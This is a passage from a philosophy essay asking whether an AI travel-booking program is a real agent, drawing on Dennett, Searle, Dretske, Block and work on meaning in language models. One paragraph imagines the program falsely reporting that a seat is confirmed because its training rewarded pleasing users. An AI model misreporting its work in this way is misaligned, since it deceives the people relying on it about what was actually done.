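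Someone could still argue that representation gives the program a real form of agency, because Ana's authority lets it change people's obligations. The program's message to the airline creates a debt only if the program has her authority to send it. A registrar has a similar power when she marries two people by saying a few words. If being able to change people's obligations is a form of agency, then Ana has given the program that form of agency.

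Ana's program has real power, but only while she permits it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a right to let an automated proxy use one's account. The permission would be revocable and limited in scope, and the account would still belong to the user. Ana could then cancel her program's authority at breakfast, and the program would still compare fares exactly as before, as it did in the run against the dummy airline.

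Corporations provide a stronger argument that a program could act for Ana. When the Ninth Circuit called the assistant a tool, it cited a definition of "person" that includes corporations, so it can't have meant that only human beings are persons. A corporation can also be an agent under the *Restatement*, so a shipping company can act for Ana without being human.

One answer is that a company acts only through its employees and directors. Hobbes thought something similar about groups. He said that a crowd becomes one person when one representative speaks for all of it, and that if the representative is an assembly, the majority's voice counts as everyone's. But Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that a group's judgements can't always simply follow those of its majority. Suppose three directors agree to drop a supplier only if it delivered late and its contract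 prohibited late delivery:

| Director | Did it deliver late? | Did the contract prohibit this? | Should we drop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. A board that wants to be consistent has to overrule the majority on at least one question, so it may drop the supplier even though two of its three directors thought it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group which manages its judgements in this way can be an agent over and above its members.

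If they are right, corporations show that an agent need not be a human being, and nobody should dismiss Ana's program just because it isn't human. But their argument depends on how a group forms its judgements and acts on them, not on whether it is incorporated. A shell company that owns a flat and never decides anything has the same legal personality as an airline, while three friends who run a book club by the board's method have none. Anyone applying this argument to the program would have to show that it forms and revises judgements as an agent does.

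The argument gives even less support to the claim that these artifacts share human nature. A corporation consists partly of human beings, speaks through them and may have been a legal person for centuries, yet nobody thinks it has become human. A program is unlikely to become human because it has authority to act for one sleeping traveller.

Those who think authority only moves rights and duties from one party to another may prefer the example of an ambassador. When a French ambassador who has the proper authority signs an agreement, France is bound, but the ambassador doesn't become a state. Her nature is the same before, during and after her appointment.

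Besides the power to sign, her position gives her a certain standing. The country where she serves may not arrest her, and an insult to her may count as an insult to France. But diplomatic immunity protects her for France's sake, and under the Vienna Convention of 1961 France may waive it even if she objects. A defender of the program could argue that it likewise gains some moral standing from Ana, but that standing would similarly exist for Ana's sake. If a vandal deleted the program halfway through a booking, Ana would have a complaint, because it was her trip. The program would have a complaint too only if the deletion were bad for the program.

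## Purposes received from a maker

Engineers built Ana's program to arrange travel, and Ana told it which trip to arrange. A vandal who deletes it in the middle of a booking frustrates a purpose, but perhaps only Ana's. Some people see the program's pursuit of a goal as a sign of a mind, because agents pursue goals. Others reply that it has a goal only in the way a shopping list does, because somebody made it for a purpose.

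Philosophers usually discuss this as a question about intentionality, the property of being about or directed at something. Ana's belief that Zurich is in Switzerland has intentionality, and so does her fear of flying, so the term covers much more than doing things on purpose. Intentionality matters for agency because the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which are all about something. If the program's states are about flights only because Ana and the engineers treat them that way, it is hard to see how those states could give the program reasons of its own.

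### Original and derived intentionality

A shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it as a reminder to buy milk, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought of milk seems different, because it would be about milk even if nobody read or used it. Philosophers who accept this contrast say that her thought has original, or intrinsic, intentionality. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, which takes its definitions from John Searle, allows that intrinsic intentionality could be entirely physical, so one can believe that brains have it and computers lack it without believing in souls.

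*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) names Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske among the philosophers who drew a sharp line between our minds and our artifacts. Searle held that artifacts have only the intentionality people lend them, and he also argued that a computer running a program only simulates thinking. Fodor agreed with him about artifacts. He was prepared to say the same of English words, which might mean something only because we use them to communicate our thoughts. Everything else that has meaning would then get it from mental states.

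Dretske thought even the most sophisticated computers of the 1980s lacked something essential to rational agents. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he required symbols to have some relevance to whatever manipulates them. The figures in a set of accounts matter to the accountant, who may lose her job over them, but not to her calculator. Unlike Searle, Dretske thought a machine built by people might later acquire original intentionality.

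Dennett rejects the whole contrast but explains its appeal through a series of examples, which he calls a "persuasive theme" and not really an argument. An encyclopedia contains information only because people designed it for their use. If we put its contents into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think there was somebody inside, but we have only made the encyclopedia more convenient. A chess computer has more independent goals, such as beating us and hiding its plans, yet it is still our toy. Such examples make it easy to conclude that no artifact could ever be different, but none of them shows that the next machine must be like the last one.

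### The vending machine in Panama

In 1985 Dennett suggested to Fodor that they discuss a simple case of error, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right about artifacts like that, but Dennett decided to pursue it.

Daniel Dennett's "two-bitser" is a machine that sells soft drinks in the United States. When somebody inserts a US quarter, the machine goes into a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. State Q means, roughly, "US quarter here now". Sometimes a disc of the right size and weight also puts the machine into state Q, and this is a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. The disc and the quarter affect the mechanism in the same way, so its physics alone doesn't make it a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-disc-detector.

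Someone then ships the machine to Panama. According to a coin dealer Dennett consulted, standard vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which American mints struck from the same stock. The machine therefore works well there without any internal change. It goes into the same physical state as before, but the state now means "quarter-balboa here now", and a US quarter counts as a fake.

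Dennett uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea of a proper function to explain whether the machine's response to its first coin in Panama means anything. A thing's proper function is what it is for, given the history that explains why it exists or persists. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they still exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their proper function. A diseased heart has the same function even though it performs it badly. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is its function from the first coin. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, and it gets a new function only when somebody puts it to use.

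The meaning of a state in Ana's program could change in the same way. Suppose a statistics office buys a copy and runs it to record how fares rise and fall. The state that meant "a seat Ana could buy" would then mean "a price to write down". If users' needs alone determine what the program's states mean, the program has no more of a view about flights than the vending machine has about money.

### A robot to guard you until 2401

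Searle, Fodor and Dretske could accept all of this. Dennett therefore imagines a much more capable artifact, made for a single purpose:

1. You want to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, and the capsule needs energy and protection for more than 400 years. Your children will be dead by then, and you can't count on your remoter descendants to care.
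2. You could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it would be stuck there if somebody decided to build a motorway through the site. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move.
3. You will be unconscious, so you can't direct the robot. It has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans as circumstances change.
4. Other people may have the same idea. Your robot may have to compete with theirs for fuel and water, or work out when an alliance would be worthwhile.
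5. To do all this, it has to monitor its own internal states, learn from mistakes and communicate. It can tell others what it takes its states to mean.
6. It sets itself subsidiary goals, some of which take a century. Some may be foolish. Another robot might even convince it to give up protecting you and serve a different mission.

You are in Ana's position, but for four centuries instead of one night. By the reasoning Dennett attributes to Fodor and the others, the robot never really decides anything. Its intentionality comes only from its role as your protector, just as the vending machine's comes only from the drinks company.

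Dennett then points out that the story is not new. Richard Dawkins had described all organisms, including human beings, as survival machines that carry genes into the future. Genes can't see danger or make plans, so over a very long time they have come to be housed in bodies that can. Our interests may differ from theirs, and we can learn to ignore them, but without them we would not exist. With its steps separated, and with its bearing on agency added at the end, the argument runs:

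1. If people design an artifact to serve their purposes, it has only derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is.
2. You designed the robot to serve your purposes, so its intentionality is only derived.
3. Natural selection designed human beings as survival machines for genes.
4. Design by natural selection and design by engineers are alike in the respect that makes intentionality derived.
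5. Human intentionality is therefore derived too.
6. Human beings are nevertheless real agents, whose beliefs and plans explain what they do.
7. So something can be a real agent even though its intentionality is derived and its makers made it to serve them.

Many people will be surer that their own intentionality is original than they are of any premise here, so they will reject step 5 and must then reject one of the premises. If they reject the first, they can no longer use the robot's origin to deny it original intentionality. To keep the first, they have to reject the comparison between engineers and evolution. Unless they can do that, being made to serve does not stop a thing from being an agent.

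This conclusion is useful against anyone who dismisses Ana's program because engineers built it for customers. But it gives no reason to think that the program is an agent, since the drinks company also made the vending machine to serve. If the robot has agency, that is because it can plan, learn and reconsider, which are abilities Dennett wrote into the story. Those abilities would be just as impressive in a robot built for no purpose.

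The argument also doesn't support the idea that the robot shares human nature. Guarding a human being doesn't make the robot human, since a locked door can do the same. Having the same kind of origin as us doesn't make something human either, since Dawkins's description also fits oaks, fleas and cuckoos.

### Selection without a designer

The obvious reply is that evolution has no designer. Your engineers chose each part of the robot knowing that you wanted to reach 2401, but genes want nothing, and Dennett himself says that they "could not be more stupid". If intentionality is derived only when it comes from someone's intentions, ours is not derived, and the fourth premise is false.

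Dennett answers that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without representing any reason. It favoured hearts because they circulate blood, not because of their pleasant rhythm. He is willing to say that "Mother Nature" had circulation in mind, but only as shorthand for facts about which organisms survived. He even sees an advantage in tracing meaning back to a process that represents nothing, because if every meaning came from an earlier meaning, the series would never end.

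This explains how we can have purposes that no one intended, but calling them "derived" stretches the word. A shopping list gets its meaning from a person who already means something by it. On Dennett's account, we get ours from a process that doesn't mean anything, and a believer in original intentionality could fairly say that "original" was supposed to cover this case. In Dennett (1994), *Postscript, 1994*, he wrote that he was dumbfounded by how willing philosophers were to dismiss the comparison with survival machines, because the biology behind it was uncontroversial. Even if it is, the biology doesn't settle how to use the word "derived".

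Even with this reply, the believer has to explain why having an intelligent maker would have the strange effect of depriving a thing of the power to decide. Suppose two robots are alike in every detail, but engineers designed one and the other came about through blind variation and selection. If only the evolved robot really decides anything, then the designed robot lacks that power because it had an intelligent maker.

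Dennett (1994) calls this kind of view "origin chauvinism" in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, and compares it to insisting that a perfect imitation of a wine must taste worse than the real thing. The imitation may infringe the vineyard's rights, but it is just as good to drink. He thinks an atom-for-atom copy of you would likewise be a feeling, conscious person, although it might have no claim to your belongings. He is discussing consciousness, but a similar point applies to agency, since the copy could go to your office and do your job.

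Dretske's own theory of meaning complicates the example. If what a state means depends on its history, a copy that came into being this morning has no history to give its thoughts meaning. Philosophers call this problem Swampman, after Donald Davidson's story in which lightning in a swamp happens to assemble a perfect double of him. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, suggests that the double's thoughts might start out meaningless but soon acquire meaning as its brain adjusts them to fit what it sees. Their meaning would then come from the creature's own lifetime, as Dretske wanted.

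Dennett also thinks that when a frog snaps at a lead pellet, only our best account of what its eye is for can settle whether the eye wrongly reported a fly or correctly reported a small dark moving thing. He thinks the same is true of our own thoughts, a conclusion that many readers will resist more strongly than the comparison itself. Saul Kripke found it bizarre to suggest that he lacked direct access to what he meant by "plus". One can side with Kripke and still accept that a thing made to serve may be an agent, since that requires only that our origin didn't prevent us from being agents.

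### Nanay's doubts about the symmetry

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, sets aside the fact that natural selection has no designer and asks whether it explains our intentionality in the way that a programmer's design explains a computer's. He gives two reasons for doubting that it does.

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection explains why organisms have the traits they do. Elliott Sober argued that selection eliminates organisms but creates nothing. Suppose a female animal has a useful mutation that her brother lacks. He dies, and she has a daughter who inherits it. The daughter has the trait because her mother had the mutation and passed it on, and her uncle's death made no difference. Karen Neander answered that selection does help to explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations.

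Nanay says only that Dennett has to take a controversial side in the dispute, and doesn't try to settle it. That side looks quite defensible for something as complicated as a mind. An eye, for example, needs many small improvements. Selection removes animals with worse eyes, which makes the next improvement more likely to occur in an animal that already has the earlier ones.

Nanay also objects that even if selection did help to explain our minds, that wouldn't make their intentionality derived. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but we wouldn't say its colour is derived from his carefulness. Calling a computer's intentionality derived implies that the programmer's work is sufficient to explain what the computer is for. Similarly, a corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others of its type, to open them.

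With a heart, the explanation has to go from what selection favoured in my ancestors' hearts to what my heart is for. It works only if my heart belongs to the same type as theirs, and Nanay thinks Dennett has no satisfactory way to say what makes it so:

- If hearts belong together because they share a function, the explanation is circular, since function was what it was supposed to explain.
- If they belong together because of their shape, a malformed heart is not a heart, and a fish's single pump hardly resembles our own.
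- If they belong together because of common descent, an eagle's wing is of the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

Dennett might restrict the last answer to recent ancestors. But the eagle's eye and the amphibian's eye seem to be of one type, although they are as far apart in time as the wing and the leg. The two cases differ because selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but began to favour forelimbs for flying, so the answer again depends on function. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not.

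This ingenious argument may prove too much, because it would also prevent biologists from explaining what hearts are for by what earlier hearts did. Many would sooner conclude that Nanay's demand for a definition of "heart" is mistaken. If the argument succeeds, Dennett loses his fourth premise, and the comparison with survival machines no longer shows that artifacts made to serve can be agents. It doesn't follow that they can't be, and Nanay insists that he has not shown that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

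His standard for derived intentionality also fits some machines better than others. A programmer's work may be enough to explain what each part of a payroll program is for. Nanay notes that some successful AI systems had acquired impressive capacities without relying on built-in routines. He adds that a more common strategy than Dennett's is to deny that such a system's intentionality is derived at all.

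### Whether a machine could learn its own purposes

Dretske's proposal starts from a doorbell, whose ring normally indicates that somebody is pressing the button. When a short circuit makes it ring, the sound doesn't indicate a visitor, but it is still *supposed to*, because the householder installed the bell for that purpose. Dretske calls this an assigned function. He wanted to find natural functions, which don't depend on anyone's purposes or interpretations, and he thought that learning could produce them.

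Suppose your robot spends its early years in the mountains, where it often hears a faint rattle shortly before a rockfall. Because retreating at that sound has repeatedly kept it from harm, an internal state that responds to the rattle comes to make the robot retreat. Your engineers knew nothing about rattles, and the state got this function because of what it indicated in the robot's own life. In a letter to Dennett, Dretske wrote that we could in principle create an artifact that "acquired original intentionality", though not one that had it at the moment of creation.

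Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is getting its meaning and the period when the meaning is fixed, and he doubted that there is one. Hail, for example, might also set off the robot's rattle-detector. If this happens while the robot is learning, the response helps determine what the state means, so the state comes to mean "rockfall or hail" and the response is correct. If hail first sets off the detector after learning is over, the same response is an error.

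Vagueness is a problem for Dretske's boundary because the boundary has to determine what the robot's states mean. Moving it by a week may turn a true alarm into a false one. Some vague boundaries are harmless, such as the one between childhood and adulthood. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, finds both theories inadequate and argues that Dretske's functional meaning does not fully account for the intentionality of beliefs.

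Dennett objected instead that if trial and error during one lifetime can give a state a natural function, there is no reason why trial and error over the lifetime of a species could not. Dretske replied that he didn't think there could be innate beliefs at all. His position is consistent, but it becomes hard to maintain when learned states can be copied.

Dennett belonged to a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was building Cog, a humanoid robot with a long artificial infancy. The team hoped to transfer whatever Cog learned to its successor, Cog-II, as part of Cog-II's innate equipment. Cog might learn to keep its protruding elbow motors from being hit, for example, and the engineers might copy the result exactly into Cog-II. On Dretske's view, Cog's states could then be about those motors in their own right, but the identical states in Cog-II would not be until Cog-II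 had learned something itself.

Dennett expected Cog to redesign itself so thoroughly that its engineers would lose their usual authority to say what its states meant. If they set it up to report green in a certain state, and after some learning it makes the same report in a slightly different state, they may no longer know what the report means. Cog's own statements could then become better evidence than the engineers' monitors. This would show that the engineers could no longer follow what was happening inside Cog. It would not settle whether Cog meant anything by its reports, since people also have trouble following the weather, which doesn't mean anything by what it does.

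### Trained language models

Unlike Cog, Ana's program probably contains a language model that acquired most of its abilities through training. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal settings whenever it predicts badly. They then fine-tune it, often by having people compare its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind they prefer.

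Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that this process can give a model's internal states meaning that doesn't depend on how people interpret them. The final version, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, sets two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Both conditions come from theories that philosophers such as Millikan and Neander developed for animals.

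According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a model trained only on text can meet the first condition because the text was written by people who deal with the world. Similarly, most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told us about it.

For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Fine-tuning then strengthens internal states that help the model answer truthfully by keeping track of facts. Tracking those facts becomes the states' function, much as pumping blood became the heart's. The model may still make mistakes, and it has to be capable of them, since a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything.

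Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how the researchers tested it with probes, separate programs that try to read a fact from a model's internal activity. The probes could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When later researchers altered the internal activity as if a piece had changed sides, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which shows that the model used its information about the board.

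When the vending machine moved to Panama, its state got a new meaning because its owner had a new use for it. By contrast, nobody needed Othello-GPT to track the board, and its developers learned that it did only by examining the model. If the states that track the board have a function, it came from what made the model's predictions succeed.

Critics have questioned what training selects for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the first stage of training rewards a model for producing probable words, whatever they mean, while fine-tuning penalises some answers because they mean the wrong thing. If training history determines a system's task, models with different training have different tasks, even when they produce similar text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, from a 2026 machine learning conference,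 goes further, arguing that the first stage gives models states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards what people believe rather than towards the world.

This objection is a good one when people judge the model's answers. If every judge wrongly thinks that an airport has a railway station, training will reward the model for agreeing with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges are trying to reward truth and usually succeed, but a theory about selection has to go by what the judges actually reward. The objection has less force when an answer's success depends on the world rather than on people's opinions. In a later summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots whose training combines images, language and movement, so that at least some of the robots' internal states survive because they help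 the robots act successfully.

Training a language model almost has the clear end that Fodor's whistle would mark, since developers usually fix a model's settings before they release it. But they choose the date for commercial and technical reasons, and may resume training later. A model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's request without any change to its settings. Ana probably uses one of many copies, which raises the problem of Cog-II. If a copy inherits the meanings its original acquired in training, Dennett was right that a machine can start work with meanings already in place.

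*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the appeal to training history. It holds that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it for, and that an internal component's function is whatever it does to contribute to this. The engineers needn't know that the component exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because the Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater.

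On this account even a trained model is like the vending machine, in that its states mean what they do because of our purposes. The account suits engineers, who want to know whether a model is doing the job they need done now. Suppose training has taught Ana's program to report success whenever that would please a user, and it reports that her seat is confirmed when it is not. If training fixes the meaning, the state behind the report may be correctly tracking what will please her. If use fixes it, the state is supposed to track the booking and is wrong. Ana will prefer the second description because of what she needs from the program, but that doesn't show whether the program has any purposes of its own.

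Even if a model's states have meaning of their own, that isn't enough to make the model an agent. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models understand anything or have minds. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their summary, asked how such a model differs from an automatic controller, which engineers also adjust until it guides behaviour successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller has a little meaning of the same sort, because meaning in their sense doesn't require understanding or a mind.

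Other writers require intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's implicit intention to refer to a particular thing, and that language models cannot have such intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* considers an attempt to apply Millikan's theory of language to these models. The paper concludes that even if the models' words map onto the world as her theory requires, the models may not be doing the mapping intentionally, so the mapping doesn't justify attributing mental states to them.

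Goldstein and Levinstein come closest to the question of agency. They argue that training satisfies the requirement of a history of selection, and that language models have robust internal representations. But they think that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act, such that what a system does is best explained as promoting its goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

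If further evidence showed that Ana's program had such goals, they would have come from its training, and the program would bring them to every job, including the thief's. Ana might not recognise them. A program that had learned above all to please its users would be an agent of a sort, but it would get her to Zurich only to please her.

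## The objection that the likeness is only functional

A sceptic can accept that states inside Ana's program mean something, and still think that people call the program an agent for a bad reason, namely that it behaves like one. A player piano can get through a Chopin waltz with every note in place, and a visitor in the next room may think that somebody is practising. But the piano is only following the holes in a paper roll. The sceptic thinks people make the visitor's mistake about Ana's program:

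1. People call the program an agent because it does what an agent would do. It compares flights, picks one and pays.
2. Something that is not an agent could do all of that.
3. So the fact that the program does it does not show that the program is an agent.

This is a good argument, but it only removes one reason for calling the program an agent. It gives no reason to deny that the program is one. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, similarly objects to judging intelligence by the tasks a machine completes, but the argument doesn't need religious premises.

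How much the objection proves depends on how far the likeness goes. Ana and her program could be alike in:

- output, if they respond in the same way to the same circumstances;
- functional organisation, if their inner states also play the same causal roles, so that each has a state representing the goal and others representing the options, and these together produce the choice;
- material or living constitution, if they consist of similar stuff or are both organisms.

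The objection is strong against anyone who argues from output alone. Philosophers disagree about whether it still works when the program has the same functional organisation as a human. A sceptic who objects that the program is not alive also needs a theory of why life matters to action.

### Two programs that book the same flight

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), supported something like the second premise. He was discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some people took passing the test to be what intelligence is. Block first improved their definition, so that being intelligent meant having the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. Then he described a machine that has this capacity and no intelligence:

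1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence.
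4. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types the fourth.

The machine could chat for an hour as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a method he got from a comic book.

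Block was writing about intelligence, but a similar case works for agency. Suppose two companies sell booking programs. One, the planning program, represents Ana's dates and budget, works out how well each flight would suit her, and picks the best one. The other, the table program, looks up each message in a gigantic list, where clerks have already decided what to send for every possible request and set of fares. The two programs always send the same messages, so both reject the flight with a nine-hour layover and book the one through Zurich.

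Ana can't tell from the messages which program she has bought, but only the planning program weighs the layover against the price. It does so that night, in response to that night's fares. In the table program's case, a clerk did the weighing, perhaps years ago, for a traveller he had only imagined, so if anyone chose Zurich, he did. Similar output is therefore not enough to show that a program has agency of its own.

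The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. With just 20 flights, each costing a whole number of pounds from 1 to 600, the table would need 600²⁰ rows to cover the fares at a single moment. That is more than 10⁵⁵ rows, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block considers a similar estimate for his conversations, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of them. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

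That answer is fair, but it limits what a sceptic can do with the example. If a complete table is impossible, a real program that copes well with fares nobody foresaw must produce its messages in some more compact way. Its output is then decent evidence of what goes on inside it, though not proof. Block warns against relying on this too heavily, because people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a much smaller table with some added tricks might do as well as most of them.

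Block also argues that an artifact could have intelligence of its own. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence would belong to the machine, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. He also thinks that intelligence can work in more than one way. If we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and published their articles, and then discovered that their minds process information quite differently from ours, it would be "crude human chauvinism", he says, to conclude that they had never been intelligent. The Martians would also be agents without being human, so a likeness that is enough to establish agency may not establish human nature.

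### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and goals and expects it to act rationally on them. For Dennett, having beliefs is just being something whose behaviour people can reliably predict from the intentional stance.

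He didn't think this made beliefs a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would still miss something if they failed to see that many different finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order for shares. Likewise, Ana's program could buy the seat through any of several servers, with different electrical signals each time. An observer who knew its goal could predict the purchase without knowing which server or signals it would use. Dung, who borrows the idea for his own account of goals, stresses that these patterns are objective rather than merely relative to an interpreter.

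John Searle thought that this confused having a mind with behaving as if one did. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compared a thirsty person with a thirsty lawn. We may call the lawn thirsty when it needs water, but nobody thinks it literally wants a drink. It has only "as if" intentionality, which in Searle's view isn't a kind of intentionality. If it were, almost everything would have a mind, including water, which runs downhill as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

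Dennett's reply to examples like these was that saying a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing about the lectern that we didn't already expect. The same is true of the water. But without crediting Ana's program with a goal, it would be very hard to predict how the program would respond to a change of fare.

But this reply doesn't separate the planning program from the table program, because the intentional stance predicts the messages of both equally well. A follower of Dennett could reasonably say that both have goals in a thin sense, but having a goal in this sense doesn't settle whether the program or a clerk did the choosing. The follower could instead require the right sort of inner process. The table program would fail that test, but the intentional stance would no longer be enough to establish agency.

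### Simulation and functional organisation

Suppose an engineer inspects Ana's program and finds that it is the planning one. It has states that represent her goal and the available flights, and these states combine to produce a choice much as Ana's thoughts would. On the functionalist theory Köhler assumes, this may be all that choosing requires.

Searle disagreed in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and asked why a simulation of thinking should be any more real. To support this, he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. He does everything a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't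 understand any Chinese. He concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics thought he had only moved the system inside himself.

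Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) agree with Searle that language models lack agency, but in *Transforming Agency* they raise a different worry about the story. They consider GPT-3, a language model from 2020, summarising a 1,750-token essay in 250 tokens (tokens are words or parts of words). By their estimate, this takes about 350 trillion arithmetic operations. A person working 40 hours a week, at ten seconds per operation, would need around 500 million years. Our sense that a man with a rulebook understands nothing may be a poor guide to a process on that scale, though this isn't evidence that the process does understand.

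The comparison with storms has another weakness, which is that simulating some activities well amounts to doing them. A machine that simulates adding 7 and 5 has added them. Ana's booking is real, since the money has gone and she has a seat, but the choice behind it might be simulated. If choosing is just representing some options, comparing them and acting on the result, the planning program chooses as a calculator adds. But the program may only be simulating a choice if choosing also requires understanding what nine hours in an airport are like. Searle believed that brains produce understanding through causal powers that a program alone can't supply, but he did not say which powers they are.

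Block imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would respond exactly as you do when you are doing philosophy. Block thinks it would be calculating paths, not doing philosophy, though he admits that this view needs more discussion. A functionalist could answer that if the calculation reproduces every state of your brain and its effects, it reproduces your thinking too. Neither side has a decisive argument, so the objection remains unsettled when two things share a functional organisation.

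Dung is on the side of function. He thinks it would be implausible to deny that an AI system was an agent if it matched human beings both in behaviour and in functional organisation, though he allows that research might one day show that agency depends on what a thing consists of. He doesn't rank all agents on a single scale. He scores them on five dimensions, and the two booking programs come out quite differently:

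| Dimension | What earns a higher score | Planning program | Table program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Calculating which action leads to the most valuable outcome | Does this for each flight | Has goals only in the minimal sense |
| Autonomy | Starting activity unprompted, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Needs Ana's request, but may rely on learning | Needs Ana's request and has learned nothing |
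| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a human intermediary | Pays the airline | Pays the airline |
| Planning | Making decisions that build on one another, using learned knowledge of what leads to what | Can do this if it has learned how | None, because the clerks fixed every step |
| Acting for reasons | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Unclear | None |

On Dung's account, agency depends first on goal-directedness. A robot that moved entirely at random might need no help from anyone, but without goals its independence would have no point, and Dung would not call it an agent.

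He also suggests ways of finding out from behaviour how a system works. Psychologists have taught rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant by separately pairing it with illness. If a rat then presses less, before it can learn that pressing now brings bad food, the value of the food was guiding it. If it presses as much as before, it was acting out of habit. Ana could try a similar test. Suppose the program has always sent her through Zurich because she likes a restaurant at the airport, and she mentions that the restaurant has closed. A program that has merely learned to pick Zurich will keep picking it until she complains about a trip, while one that keeps track of why Zurich was good can change at once. The complete table would also pass this test, because its clerks anticipated every case, but no real company makes its programs that way.

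### Agency at a chosen level of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to avoid questions about minds altogether. They call something an agent if it meets three criteria:

1. Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

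An artifact has to meet the criteria for agency at a given "level of abstraction", meaning a set of features an observer has chosen to look at. For example, in the early 1960s the computer scientist Donald Michie made a machine that played noughts and crosses, using about 300 matchboxes of coloured beads. Each box stood for a position in the game, and a bead drawn from the box gave the next move. After each game Michie added beads for moves that had led to a win and removed beads for moves that had led to a loss, so the machine gradually improved. An opponent who saw only the moves would say that the machine was changing the rules it played by, but someone who watched the beads would say that the rules stayed the same, because they included one for adding and removing beads.

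Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction. At Ana's level, her program meets all three criteria because it answers her, works on its own overnight, and has stopped suggesting an airline she complained about. An engineer who can see the code may find one fixed procedure for reading stored notes and conclude that the program isn't adaptable. On Floridi and Sanders's view, both can be right at their own levels.

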